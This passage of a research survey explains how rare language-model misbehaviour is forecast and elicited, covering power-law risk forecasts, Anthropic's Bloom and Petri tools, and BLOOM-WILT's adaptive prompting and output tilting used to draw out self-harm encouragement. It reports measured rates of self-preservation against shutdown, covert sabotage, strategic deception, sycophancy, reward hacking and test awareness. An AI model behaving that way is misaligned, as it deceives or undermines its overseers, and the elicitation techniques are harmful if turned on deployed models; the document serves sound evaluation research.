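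Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to step 2. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the fit assigns the highest score a rarity of 1 in 1,001. The score's true rarity varies between test sets and averages about 1 in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The fit therefore treats the top score as more common than it is on average, which makes the line climb too fast. They found that, with ten points, this effect raises the average forecast however far the tester extends the line. Assigning different rarities to the scores can remove the bias, but not the random error.

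### Choosing a generator by cost

A tester with a fixed budget may have to choose between many prompts from a cheap generator and fewer, better prompts from an expensive one. Suppose the measurements above came from a cheap generator, and the budget covers 100,000 of its prompts. A second generator costs ten times as much per prompt, so the budget covers only 10,000 of its prompts. Its top 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 prompts have elicitation probabilities of 10⁻⁴·⁵ and 10⁻³.

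The expensive generator does better than the cheap one when both produce the same number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, its forecast worst-query risk is 1%, compared with 0.2% for the cheap generator. But 100,000 prompts from the cheap generator cost the same as those 10,000 and have a forecast of 1.7%, so the cheap generator is the better choice. The two would break even if the expensive generator cost about five times as much per prompt, instead of ten.

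In the misuse experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether the forecasts could pick the better prompt generator for a given budget, the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku or the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 100 to 1,000 prompts from each, assumed that Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much, and compared budgets that would buy 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku prompts. The forecasts picked the better generator in 63% of 223 combinations, while always choosing the generator that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

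The overall figure is only a modest improvement, though many of the wrong choices made little difference because the generators performed almost equally well. The team also noticed that its forecasts were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. This bias should favour the cheap generator, whose forecasts have to extrapolate 10 to 100 times as far.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

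Jones and colleagues studied what happens as a tester tries new prompts. A different power law can appear when a tester keeps retrying a fixed set of cases, such as maths problems or harmful requests. Earlier researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate often falls as a power of the number of attempts. Once most cases have succeeded, this quantity nearly equals the share that have not.

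This was puzzling, because no single case behaves that way. For a case with success probability p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential pattern for each of 128 maths problems and 159 harmful requests. They attributed the power law to variation in p between cases. The easy cases succeed early, and the average then depends on increasingly hard ones.

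Suppose p follows a Beta(0.3, 1) distribution, so the share of cases with p below x is x^0.3. A quarter of the cases then have p below 1%, and about 6% have p below 1 in 10,000. After k attempts, there has been a hit in nearly every case with p far above 1/k but in almost none with p far below it. The share still without a hit is therefore close to the share with p below 1/k, which is k^−0.3.

The exact calculation averages (1 − p)^k over the distribution. For large k it gives about 0.90 × k^−0.3, so about 22% of cases have no hit after 100 attempts and 6% have none after 10,000. The constant 0.90 is Γ(1.3), where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives the law for any Beta(α, β) distribution, with Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) as the constant and −α as the exponent.

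The average p in this example is 23%, but one case in 18 would still have no hit after 10,000 attempts. If every case had this probability, almost none would be without a hit after 100 attempts, so a tester who knew only the average would expect to finish long before 10,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears when the density of cases near p = 0 also follows a power law and, under mild conditions, only then. This explained why Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception in the earlier data. It complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard cases, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

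The power law for the share of cases still without a hit depends on the lowest values of p, and the one for worst-query risk depends on the highest. A tester who has to estimate p by sampling should therefore concentrate on the prompts at the relevant end. For worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts whose p is unlikely to be among the highest. For the share of cases still without a hit, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) recommend spending most attempts on the hardest cases, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

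Kazdan and colleagues also object to forecasting that share by fitting a straight line to success rates at different numbers of attempts. The points come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. They instead fit a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts. Both objections also apply to the Gumbel-tail line, because its ten points are ranked scores from a single test set and the highest is the noisiest.

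### Ten points, extended a long way

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores range from roughly the top 1 in 100 prompts to the top 1 in 1,000. The line fitted to them therefore covers one power of ten and has to extend over two more to reach 100,000 prompts. From a test of 100 prompts, it has to extend over three, the furthest Jones and colleagues checked. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extending it over six, though they argue that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

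Small measurement errors change the forecast more when it extrapolates that far. In the worked example, the forecast is that one prompt in 2.4 billion has an elicitation probability above 50%. If the measured probability for the top 1-in-1,000 prompt had been 0.0063% instead of 0.01%, the forecast would be one in 25 billion.

Fitting the line to more scores makes it steadier, but the extra scores lie further from the extreme, where the line may have a different slope. Schwarzer and Niekum used the top 50 of 250 scores in one experiment, because with fewer points even a perfectly straight tail gives large errors. Jones and colleagues gave no margin of error for individual forecasts and listed adding one among the improvements still to make.

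### Prompts missing from the test set

Extending the line further cannot correct for a test set that lacks the kind of prompt that causes the behaviour. Suppose one system prompt in 10,000 gives the target a whimsical personality, which makes it mention goblins. A test of 1,000 system prompts would have about a 90% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 would include about ten. If the test missed them, its highest scores would all come from ordinary system prompts and the forecast would be too low, even though both sets came from the same source.

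Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this kind of failure on real prompts. They took user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low. That forecast covered only about an eightfold increase in the number of prompts, while the worst-query forecasts in the two main experiments of Jones and colleagues covered at least a tenfold increase.

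This is the most serious evidence against relying on the method for ordinary use, since the original experiments used only prompts from a generator. It covers one behaviour, one collection of messages and fairly small models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a better result from a related method, which used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to forecast the worst-query risk of the other 70%. That test was easier, partly because the forecast covered little more than twice as many requests as it was based on. The set also contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and was split at random, so versions of the same request could fall in both parts.

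Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy was to fine-tune small models so that the highest scores in a large prompt set would fall on the line fitted to a small set. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needed a safeguard, because without one the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

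All these forecasts also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the two distributions differ, although users find new purposes for a model and attackers adapt to its answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give extremely long or repetitive replies, and found that the estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts. They advise against reading these estimates as rates in real use.

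Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real queries and refit the line as new queries arrive. This would show how close the model had come to producing the behaviour and how much longer it could run at low risk.

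## Bloom, which turns a behaviour description into a test suite

Jones and colleagues could measure misaligned answers without a judge because each answer was a single known letter. Most behaviours have no fixed wording, and some take several turns to appear. In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool for testing such behaviours. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom uses language models to write scenarios, hold the conversations and score them. Gupta and colleagues, who built Bloom, produced tests for four behaviours in a few days.

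### From a sentence to a scored transcript

The team checked the tool on several harmless quirks, including one they call "increasing pep". An assistant with this quirk becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. A test for it has four stages, shown here with an invented scenario:

1. *Understanding.* A model reads the behaviour description and any example transcripts, then writes a fuller account of the behaviour and why it matters. For pep, it might point out that an assistant that is equally cheerful throughout doesn't count. The later stages reuse this account, which keeps their models on the subject and makes them less likely to refuse the work.
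2. *Ideation.* A model writes the scenarios. Each one sets out the situation, the simulated user, the target's system prompt and an example of how the behaviour might appear. In one scenario, a man asks a hardware shop's assistant how to bleed a radiator and keeps coming back with small questions.
3. *Rollout.* A model writes the system prompt and the man's first message, then plays the man for the rest of the conversation. If the target has tools, the same model makes up their output. The conversation ends when it reaches the turn limit or when this model decides that it has brought out the behaviour.
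4. *Judgment.* A judge reads the transcript and gives it a behaviour presence score from 1 to 10. If the first answer was a plain list of steps and the fifth hailed the man as a radiator champion, the score might be 9. The judge can also rate other qualities, such as realism. A "meta-judge" then writes a report on the whole suite.

The ideation and rollout models together serve as the generator. Bloom's main result is the *elicitation rate*, which is the hit rate of a whole suite at the threshold of 7, not the elicitation probability of a single prompt. The rate ignores how far scores fall from the threshold, so one suite can have a higher rate than another but a lower average score. If every rollout scores 6, the rate is zero and the average is 6. If half score 10 and half score 1, the rate is 50% and the average is 5.5.

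The rate also depends on a rollout model that, unlike most users, tries to bring out the behaviour. *Story Imprinting* (2026) removed this pressure when it used Bloom to test whether a model gives harmful advice after a rude message. The model playing the user was not told which behaviour was being tested. It was instructed to act like a normal user and, in some conversations, to be rude once.

### Why the seed matters

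Bloom's seed is a configuration file that contains the behaviour description, any example transcripts, the choice of models and settings such as the number of turns. Bloom normally writes new scenarios on each run, so the seed defines the test rather than a list of prompts. Anthropic advises researchers to cite the seed with every result.

In a case study on self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour its own work, Gupta and colleagues gave the target model several poems, code snippets or interviews, marked one as its own, and asked it to pick the best. They counted any choice of its own work as bias, whatever reason it gave. A target that chose at random would therefore have an elicitation rate of 33% with three options and 20% with five, so readers need to know the number of options to tell whether a rate indicates bias.

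The team also tested whether the settings changed the ranking of four Claude models. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation. It was only 0.38 when they varied how much the model running the test reasoned, where random rankings would average 0.25. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model under nearly every setting, so Anthropic's description of the rankings as largely consistent is fair for that model, but not for the other three.

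Even leaving a detail out of a seed can change the scores. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) set Bloom's scenarios in 12 countries and compared them with scenarios that named no country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.8 out of 10 for political bias when no country was named and 2.7 across the 12 countries. The scenarios without a country tended to involve the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while some of the others raised religion or colonial history. But each average without a country came from only nine rollouts, and the difference was within the margin of error for most of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour.

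Some studies also lower Bloom's usual threshold of 7. *Story Imprinting* counts scores of 5 or more, and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold just above 5. Their rates are not directly comparable with those from studies that use 7.

### Ten scenarios or fifty

The diversity setting determines how many of the scenarios in a suite are separate ideas. A value of 0.2 gives the suite mentioned earlier, with ten base scenarios and four variations of each. A variation might change the name of the man with the radiator, or the make of the radiator.

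Low diversity is useful for checking whether small changes affect the result, but it makes the estimated elicitation rate less precise. The earlier formula for clustered samples gives the loss of precision, with m = 5 for the five versions of each scenario. If ρ, the similarity of results within a group, is 0.5, the 50 rollouts are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. If all five versions always give the same result, the 50 rollouts are equivalent to ten. For an elicitation rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 independent rollouts, 24 with 17 and 31 with ten.

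Gupta and colleagues checked the diversity setting by generating six suites with different values and having the meta-judge rate their variety without access to those values. The ratings followed the setting closely. However, a high setting doesn't guarantee 50 unrelated tests, because the same model still generates all the scenarios.

### Four behaviours in sixteen models

Alongside the tool, the team published results for 16 models from late 2025 and earlier. They tested four behaviours:

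- *Delusional sycophancy* means going along with a user's delusions, such as a belief in telepathic contact with a pet.
- *Instructed long-horizon sabotage* means secretly carrying out a harmful side task during a long job.
- *Self-preservation* means resisting shutdown or replacement.
- *Self-preferential bias* is the tendency described above.

For each model and behaviour, the researchers generated three suites of 100 rollouts, for a total of 19,200. Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage. According to Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.5 had elicitation rates of 0% for sycophancy and sabotage, 10% for self-preservation and 43% for self-preferential bias. DeepSeek V3's rates were between 70% and 91%. A model with a low rate for one behaviour could have high rates for others. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, had a rate of 2% for sycophancy but between 42% and 74% for the other three.

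The system prompt ordered the target to carry out the side task covertly, so the sabotage figures measure whether a model can and will follow such an order. They are weak evidence of whether it would sabotage a job unprompted.

Claude models had the lowest rates overall, and the judge was also a Claude model. Simple favouritism is unlikely to explain this, since the judge, Opus 4.1, gave itself a rate of 85% for self-preservation. Evaluation awareness is a more serious concern, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Only four models repeatedly indicated that they were in a test or doubted the setting, and three of those, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, also had rates at or near zero for sycophancy and sabotage. In a separate check of self-preferential bias in Sonnet 4.5, the team discarded rollouts that the judge had marked as unrealistic, invalid or recognised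 as tests, and the elicitation rate rose only slightly.

Suites of this size work well for behaviours that are fairly common when the test prompts are designed to elicit them. By the rule of three, even 300 independent rollouts in which the behaviour never appeared would only show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below about 1%.

### Ten quirks and one failure

Nobody knows the true rate of these behaviours in the 16 models, so the benchmark cannot show whether Bloom measures them correctly. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested Bloom on behaviours they had planted, using system prompts to give Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 one of ten quirks. They compared each quirky model with the same model without the prompt. They generated each 50-rollout suite three times and hid the quirk's instructions from the rollout model and the judge.

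Bloom separated the quirky model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks, with or without example transcripts. The elicitation rate rose from near zero to about 70% for defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and to about 44% for deferring to users who are wrong. The model with increasing pep had a rate of nearly 100%.

The exception was self-promotion. With example transcripts, the ordinary model had a rate of about 65% and the quirky one about 57%. The team read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model really did promote itself about as often as the quirky one. The scenarios could still have hidden a difference that would appear in less leading conversations. According to the meta-judge, the target promoted itself when asked directly to compare itself with human alternatives, whereas the planted quirk was a subtle bias in how it presented information.

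The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because Bloom's search for each quirk started from the same description the team had used to create it. Most of the quirks were common, too. The results therefore support using Bloom to compare models when the behaviour is frequent and well described, but they don't show that it can find something that happens once in 10,000 conversations. Models trained to hide a behaviour, such as those in the later AuditBench trial, are a harder test.

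### Forty transcripts to check the judge

To check the judge, the team scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order. Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. The Claude models had an advantage because the team had refined the judging instructions by correcting mistakes that Claude models made.

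Forty transcripts are enough to show that some models are much better judges than others. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and −0.1 to 0.5 for GPT-OSS-120B. For Sonnet 4.5 it is about 0.54 to 0.87, so the sample does not clearly show which of the top two is better. The transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show how well the judge recognises any one of them.

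A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate either. A judge that added two points to every score would keep the transcripts in the same order but turn every 5 and 6 into a hit. The team therefore also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most often in the low and high groups.

For rare behaviour, what matters most is the judge's false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags a harmless conversation. Even if all 40 transcripts had been harmless and the judge had flagged none of them, that rate could be as high as 7%. If the behaviour occurred in 1% of rollouts, a judge with a 7% rate would produce about seven false alarms for every real hit.

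*SurvAIval* (2026), a separate test of self-preservation in AI agents, includes a larger check of its judge against human labels. Four authors labelled 160 episodes, with at least two people labelling each. Their agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with them was 0.77 on labelled episodes not used to tune its instructions. Two judge models agreed with each other at 0.90 over all 6,944 episodes, so agreement between judges can be a poor guide to their agreement with people.

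Gupta and colleagues also had each judge score the same transcripts five times. Scores from Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied much more. Consistent scores make a result easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

People sometimes disagree about what counts as the behaviour. Ayad and colleagues asked 60 people in 12 countries to label borderline cases, such as whether an AI that raises practical concerns before a shutdown is showing self-preservation. The cases covered 11 such questions, and the majority answer was the same in every country for only one. The best judge agreed with the majority labels at a weighted kappa of 0.63, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. People from the same country agreed with one another at only 0.28 overall. The researchers chose the cases because they were debatable, so agreement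 on ordinary transcripts should be higher. A tester can avoid some of these disputes by settling borderline cases in the behaviour description.

### A different generator gives a different result

Gupta and colleagues took one set of scenarios for each of three quirks and had four different models run the conversations. For the quirk "increasing pep", the quirky and ordinary models' scores differed by only about one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about six points when the other three did, even though the scenarios and judge were the same. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have thought the quirk was barely noticeable.

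The choice of ideation model also affects the test suite. The team asked four models to write 100 questions each to test for political bias. Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions about the target's opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. GPT-5's questions were almost all politically neutral, Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's, and Kimi K2 wrote many more with a conservative slant. The same target could therefore get a different score on each set.

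Adding two politically charged examples made the questions more charged on both sides. Letting the model search the web, and suggesting it look at the two main American parties' websites, made the questions mostly neutral and focused on policy. The team states in its summary that the ideation model's reasoning effort made no meaningful difference, but reports in its appendix that turning reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.

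Ayad and colleagues compared newer models for the same roles. Human reviewers, choosing blind between pairs of scenarios, preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 80% of its comparisons and GPT-5.1's in 27.5%. Ayad and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash to play the user because its average score for eliciting the behaviours was 4.09, close to the 4.32 of the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. Choosing a model for its high scores is better suited to finding a behaviour than to estimating how often users would see it.

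### Scenarios that can go either way

Across the team's five runs of each scenario, scores varied most for scenarios with averages in the middle of the scale. This is partly due to the scale itself. A scenario can average close to 1 or 10 only if nearly all its scores are near that end, while an average in the middle can also come from a mix of low and high scores.

Gupta and colleagues found that scenarios with middling average scores were sensitive to small differences in the conversation and could go either way, although a scenario could also average 5 by scoring 5 every time. In the radiator scenario, a joke from the simulated user might make the target peppy in one run, while a curt "thanks" keeps it calm in the next. Testers learn the most from repeating scenarios like this one.

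The variations made at a diversity of 0.2 showed the same pattern. Among groups of five related scenarios, those with middling averages varied more than those that nearly always succeeded or failed.

### Petri and the 2026 version

Bloom can measure a behaviour only after someone has described it, so nobody could have used it to look for the goblins before someone at OpenAI noticed them. Petri, a tool Anthropic had released earlier, in October 2025, is meant for more open-ended exploration. Its users write instructions for particular scenarios, and a judge scores each conversation for many kinds of behaviour. Petri's auditor, the model that runs the conversation, can return to an earlier point and try another message, or write the beginning of the target's reply. The original Bloom had neither feature. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how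 common it is.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new release, Petri 3.0, integrates Bloom. In the resulting version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Petri's auditor runs the conversations, and users can enable returning to an earlier point.

Petri Bloom also replaces the diversity number with named variations, such as added emotional pressure. Five scenarios plus two variations of each make 15 tests, which still fall into five related groups. The tool writes a scoring guide for each behaviour, and Meridian Labs' *Pipeline* lists the guide's score bands as 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. The original threshold of 7 therefore falls inside the 5–7 band instead of between two bands.

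A more useful change lets testers edit the scenarios and keep them for later runs. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) generated 36 valid self-preservation scenarios and used the same set for every model, which removes one reason why two models might score differently. Across three audits of one model, the average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, though three audits give only a rough estimate.

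They don't keep everything the target sees constant. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* criticises Petri because its auditor, by default, makes up new data and user replies on each run, so repeats of a scenario are hard to compare. Petri Bloom also uses this auditor.

Unrealistic conversations are another weakness. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied how easily Petri's coding tests could be distinguished from real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the study's realism measure from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking, which means gaming a task's success measure, did not change significantly.

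Anthropic says Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but mentions no such role for Bloom. Bloom has reproduced one result from Sonnet 4.5's system card (the report Anthropic published about the new model), a ranking of four Claude models by self-preferential bias.

The main criticism of Bloom as a tool for finding rare behaviour comes from Skapars and Manino, who argue that its hit rate stays low because its generation is not adaptive.

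## BLOOM-WILT and the samples it saves

In Bloom, a conversation that scores 1 out of 10 doesn't influence the next one. Skapars and Manino's BLOOM-WILT keeps Bloom's scenarios and judge, but it runs each scenario several times, and its generator uses the scores of earlier attempts to steer later ones towards the behaviour. It also biases the target model's word choices the same way. BLOOM-WILT aims to find examples of the behaviour, whereas Bloom mainly measures how often it occurs. A developer can use a transcript to find the cause of a fault, train the fault out or improve a monitor.

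### Revising the user's approach

The adaptive input loop is based on PAIR, a 2023 method in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. The scenario and the target's system prompt stay fixed, and only the simulated user's approach changes:

1. The generator plays the user for three turns, and the judge scores the transcript.
2. The generator reads the latest transcripts and the log of earlier strategies and scores.
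3. It writes a new strategy and the next opening message together. Its instructions are to build on the best attempt so far, return to that attempt if the latest one did worse, make small changes after a high score and try a new framing after a low one.
4. The new strategy guides the user's later messages in that conversation.

In a search for goblins, a plain question about a slow laptop might score 1. The generator could then have the user complain that the laptop has a mind of its own. If the target blames a mischievous creature, the generator can keep the complaint in the next attempt and add a request for an explanation that a child would enjoy.

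The generator could get a high score most quickly by having the user bring up goblins, but the result would be worthless. Its instructions therefore forbid having the user supply what the target is supposed to say, and the judge gives lower scores when the user asks for the behaviour directly.

### Tilting the target's replies

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Output tilting changes the odds of that draw. At each step, the software computes two sets of probabilities from the same weights. One set comes from the target as it normally is, and the other from the same model with instructions to show the behaviour. It combines them as follows:

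score of a token = log p(normal target) + β × log p(instructed target).

The softmax function turns the scores back into probabilities. This is the same as multiplying the first probability by the second raised to the power β, then rescaling so the results add up to 1. When β is 0, the target is unchanged, and higher values tilt it further.

A probability floor keeps the software from choosing very unlikely tokens by removing any token to which the normal target gives a probability below 1 in 10,000. If that removes every token, the software chooses the one to which the normal target gives the highest probability.

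Suppose a reply begins "Your laptop is slow because of a background", and only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Normal target | Instructed target | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| program | 98.995% | 1% | 77.3% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| goblin | 1% | 29% | 22.7% | 89.5% | 99.6% |
| hobgoblin | 0.005% | 70% | removed | removed | removed |

At β = 2, "goblin" scores −4.61 + 2 × (−1.24), or about −7.08, while "program" scores about −9.22. The gap of 2.14 makes "goblin" 8.5 times as likely as "program". The instructed target is most likely to produce "hobgoblin", but the normal target would produce it only once in 20,000 times, so the floor removes it. Without the floor, the software would draw "hobgoblin" 6.5% of the time at β = 3.

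### Four small models and eight behaviours

Skapars and Manino tested four open models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. A larger model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, was both generator and judge. Seven of the eight behaviours were unwanted, such as political bias, self-preservation and strategic deception, and the eighth was the goblin habit. Every method used the same 100 scenarios for each behaviour, and each conversation had three turns.

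Every method got about the same computing time, enough for eight plain rollouts per scenario, seven with adaptive input or five with tilting. The researchers chose β separately for each model and behaviour, using 15 other scenarios.

The main comparison tested whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm. The table gives the average behaviour presence score as a percentage, so 10 out of 10 is 100%. It also gives the average probability that the normal target assigned to each token of its reply.

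| Method | Rollouts per scenario | Mean presence | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one rollout | 1 | 23.5% | 50.4% |
| Plain, best of 8 | 8 | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Adaptive input | 7 | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| Output tilting | 5 | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both | 5 | 100.0% | 56.0% |

The researchers kept one transcript per scenario for every method with several rollouts. These percentages can't be compared with the elicitation rates Anthropic published for Bloom, which count the rollouts scoring at least 7.

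Tilting alone came so close to the maximum that adaptive input could add almost nothing. Without tilting, adaptive input added 15 points to best-of-8. Huang and colleagues also found a large benefit from adapting to the target. Their adaptive methods averaged success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on three tasks, while fixed conversations from existing benchmarks elicited few or no failures.

Searching for individual tokens to add to the user's message worked less well. Two gradient-free versions reached 31.7% and 33.5%, well below the score for eight ordinary rollouts. They also left obviously out-of-place words in the messages, such as "weight. weight." at the end of a question about a business deal.

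The full method scored higher than best-of-8 in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, but the size of the gain varied widely by model. Averaged over the eight behaviours, it was 42 points for Qwen, 29 for Phi, 23 for Llama and only 2 for Gemma-4-E4B. Both losses were on Gemma, by 2.4 points for self-harm encouragement and 2.2 for strategic deception, and three of the method's six wins on that model were by two points or less.

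The goblin results show the same split. Best-of-8 had found almost no goblins in any of the four models. With both parts of the method, the mean score rose to 96% for Qwen, 86% for Llama and 85% for Phi, but only to 12% for Gemma. In one scenario, a culinary student asks for a molecular explanation of how food browns. The tilted Llama model compared the reaction to "the intricate social dynamics of a goblin tribe", while Gemma explained the chemistry.

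### How many plain samples match one tilted sample

The main comparison shows how much more tilting finds in the same time, but not how many plain samples would match it. In another experiment on the same model and behaviour, a single tilted reply scored about as high as the best of eight plain three-turn conversations, which contain 24 replies in total.

The saving in computing time is smaller, because a tilted rollout takes roughly 1.6 times as long as a plain one (five took about as long as eight plain ones). Generating 24 plain replies therefore takes roughly 15 times as long as generating one tilted reply. A best-of-8 run on 100 scenarios took about 50 minutes on two GPUs, so one tilted reply per scenario would take a little over three minutes.

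The ratio could be very different for another behaviour, even one with the same average score for a single plain rollout. Best-of-N depends on how often plain sampling produces a very high score, and the average doesn't show that. Imagine three behaviours for which one plain rollout scores 1.9 out of 10 on average, while one tilted rollout scores 9.

| How the plain scores are spread | Plain rollouts per scenario for the best to average 9 |
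|---|---|
| 10% score 10, the rest score 1 | 21 |
| 0.25% score 10, 44% score 3, the rest score 1 | 778 |
| One scenario in ten always scores 10, the others always score 1 | no number is enough |

In the first case, the chance that a scenario produces no 10 in 21 attempts is (0.9)^21, or about 0.11, so about 89% of scenarios have produced one by then. In the second, most of the average comes from mild scores of 3, which extra sampling can't turn into 10s. In the third, repeats add nothing because each scenario always gives the same result.

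The main comparison shows some of this effect. If every scenario had the same chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scored 1, an average of 23.5% would mean a 15% chance of a 10 on each attempt. The best of eight attempts would then average about 75%. The measured figure was 51%, so either many scores were in the middle of the range or some scenarios kept scoring low over repeated attempts.

A tester therefore can't predict the saving from a handful of plain rollouts. The number of samples needed also depends on the tilted score, since a 6 is much easier to match than a 10.

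Longer conversations can also help. With tilting, adding turns and adding rounds both raised Qwen's score for self-harm encouragement, but adding turns reduced token probability less.

### What a tilted transcript proves

A tilted transcript shows that the target can produce a particular reply without sampling any extremely unlikely token. In the main comparison, the least likely token in the tilted replies had a probability of about 1 in 7,700. Plain sampling sets no minimum token probability, and its least likely token had a probability of about 1 in 5.6 million.

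Replies sampled only from a target instructed to show the behaviour would be weaker evidence, because the normal target gives them much lower probability. When Skapars and Manino sampled this way, with no floor, the mean presence was 99.0%, but the geometric mean of the token probabilities under the normal target was 13%, compared with 28% for best-of-8 and 37% for tilting. A few very unlikely tokens lower a geometric mean more than they lower an ordinary average.

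The replies were also more likely under the model that produced them than under the others. Llama assigned the tokens in its own transcripts an average probability of 68%, while the other three models assigned them 44% to 51%, so the method had not found one stock reply that was likely under all four models.

None of this measures how often the behaviour occurs naturally. In the laptop example, the target produces "goblin" 1% of the time normally and 99.6% of the time when tilted, but the target itself hasn't changed. A reply that needs three separate choices, each with a probability of 1%, will occur about once in a million attempts, even though each choice is a hundred times above the floor.

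Averaging the token probabilities hides these choices. If 99 tokens in a 100-token reply each have a probability of 54% and one has a probability of 1%, the mean is 53.5%, compared with 54% without the unlikely token. Yet that token may be the point where the reply turns from sensible advice to goblins. Later tokens about goblins then become more likely because the conversation already contains one. A first reply that leans towards goblins has the same effect on the second and third turns.

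Tilting can also raise token probabilities for a reason unrelated to the behaviour. When the normal and instructed targets assign the same probabilities, the formula multiplies each probability by a power of itself, which favours tokens that were already likely, much as lowering the sampling temperature does. At β = 1.5, the value used in the main comparison, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 84%, 15% and 1%, and the average normal probability of the chosen token rises from 46% to 55%. The plain rollouts used a temperature of 1, so plain sampling at a lower temperature would be a fairer comparison for plausibility.

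A high token probability thus helps filter out gibberish and forced replies, but it is a poor guide to frequency. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reweights samples from an altered model to recover the true rate. Skapars and Manino do not reweight theirs, because they want the examples themselves.

### One judge for searching and scoring

In these experiments, the judge's scores guided the adaptive input loop, helped choose which transcript to keep and supplied the final result. The judge scored each transcript only once, so a score that was too high by chance could affect all three.

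Taking the best of several attempts makes such mistakes more likely to affect the result. If a judge wrongly gives a high score to 3% of harmless transcripts, eight attempts will produce at least one false alarm in 22% of scenarios. Over hundreds of attempts, nearly every scenario would have one. These false alarms would make plain sampling seem to catch up too soon, so the saving from tilting could look smaller than it is.

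*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, found many false alarms in tests of harmful requests. One judge had flagged 6,642 replies as harmful, but human labellers agreed about only 1,437 of them. In one comparison, a best-of-N attack appeared most successful but came last after a correction for false alarms. Other judges did little better than chance on balanced sets of these replies. That result probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary transcripts, because the sample left out the many clear refusals that judges classify easily.

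Skapars and Manino checked their main comparison by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same transcripts.

| Method | Did the original judge help choose the reply? | Original judge | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token search on the user's message, first version | no | 31.7% | 33.4% |
| Token search on the user's message, second version | no | 33.5% | 33.4% |
| Plain, best of 8 | yes | 51.0% | 44.3% |
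| Token search on the reply | yes | 51.3% | 45.5% |
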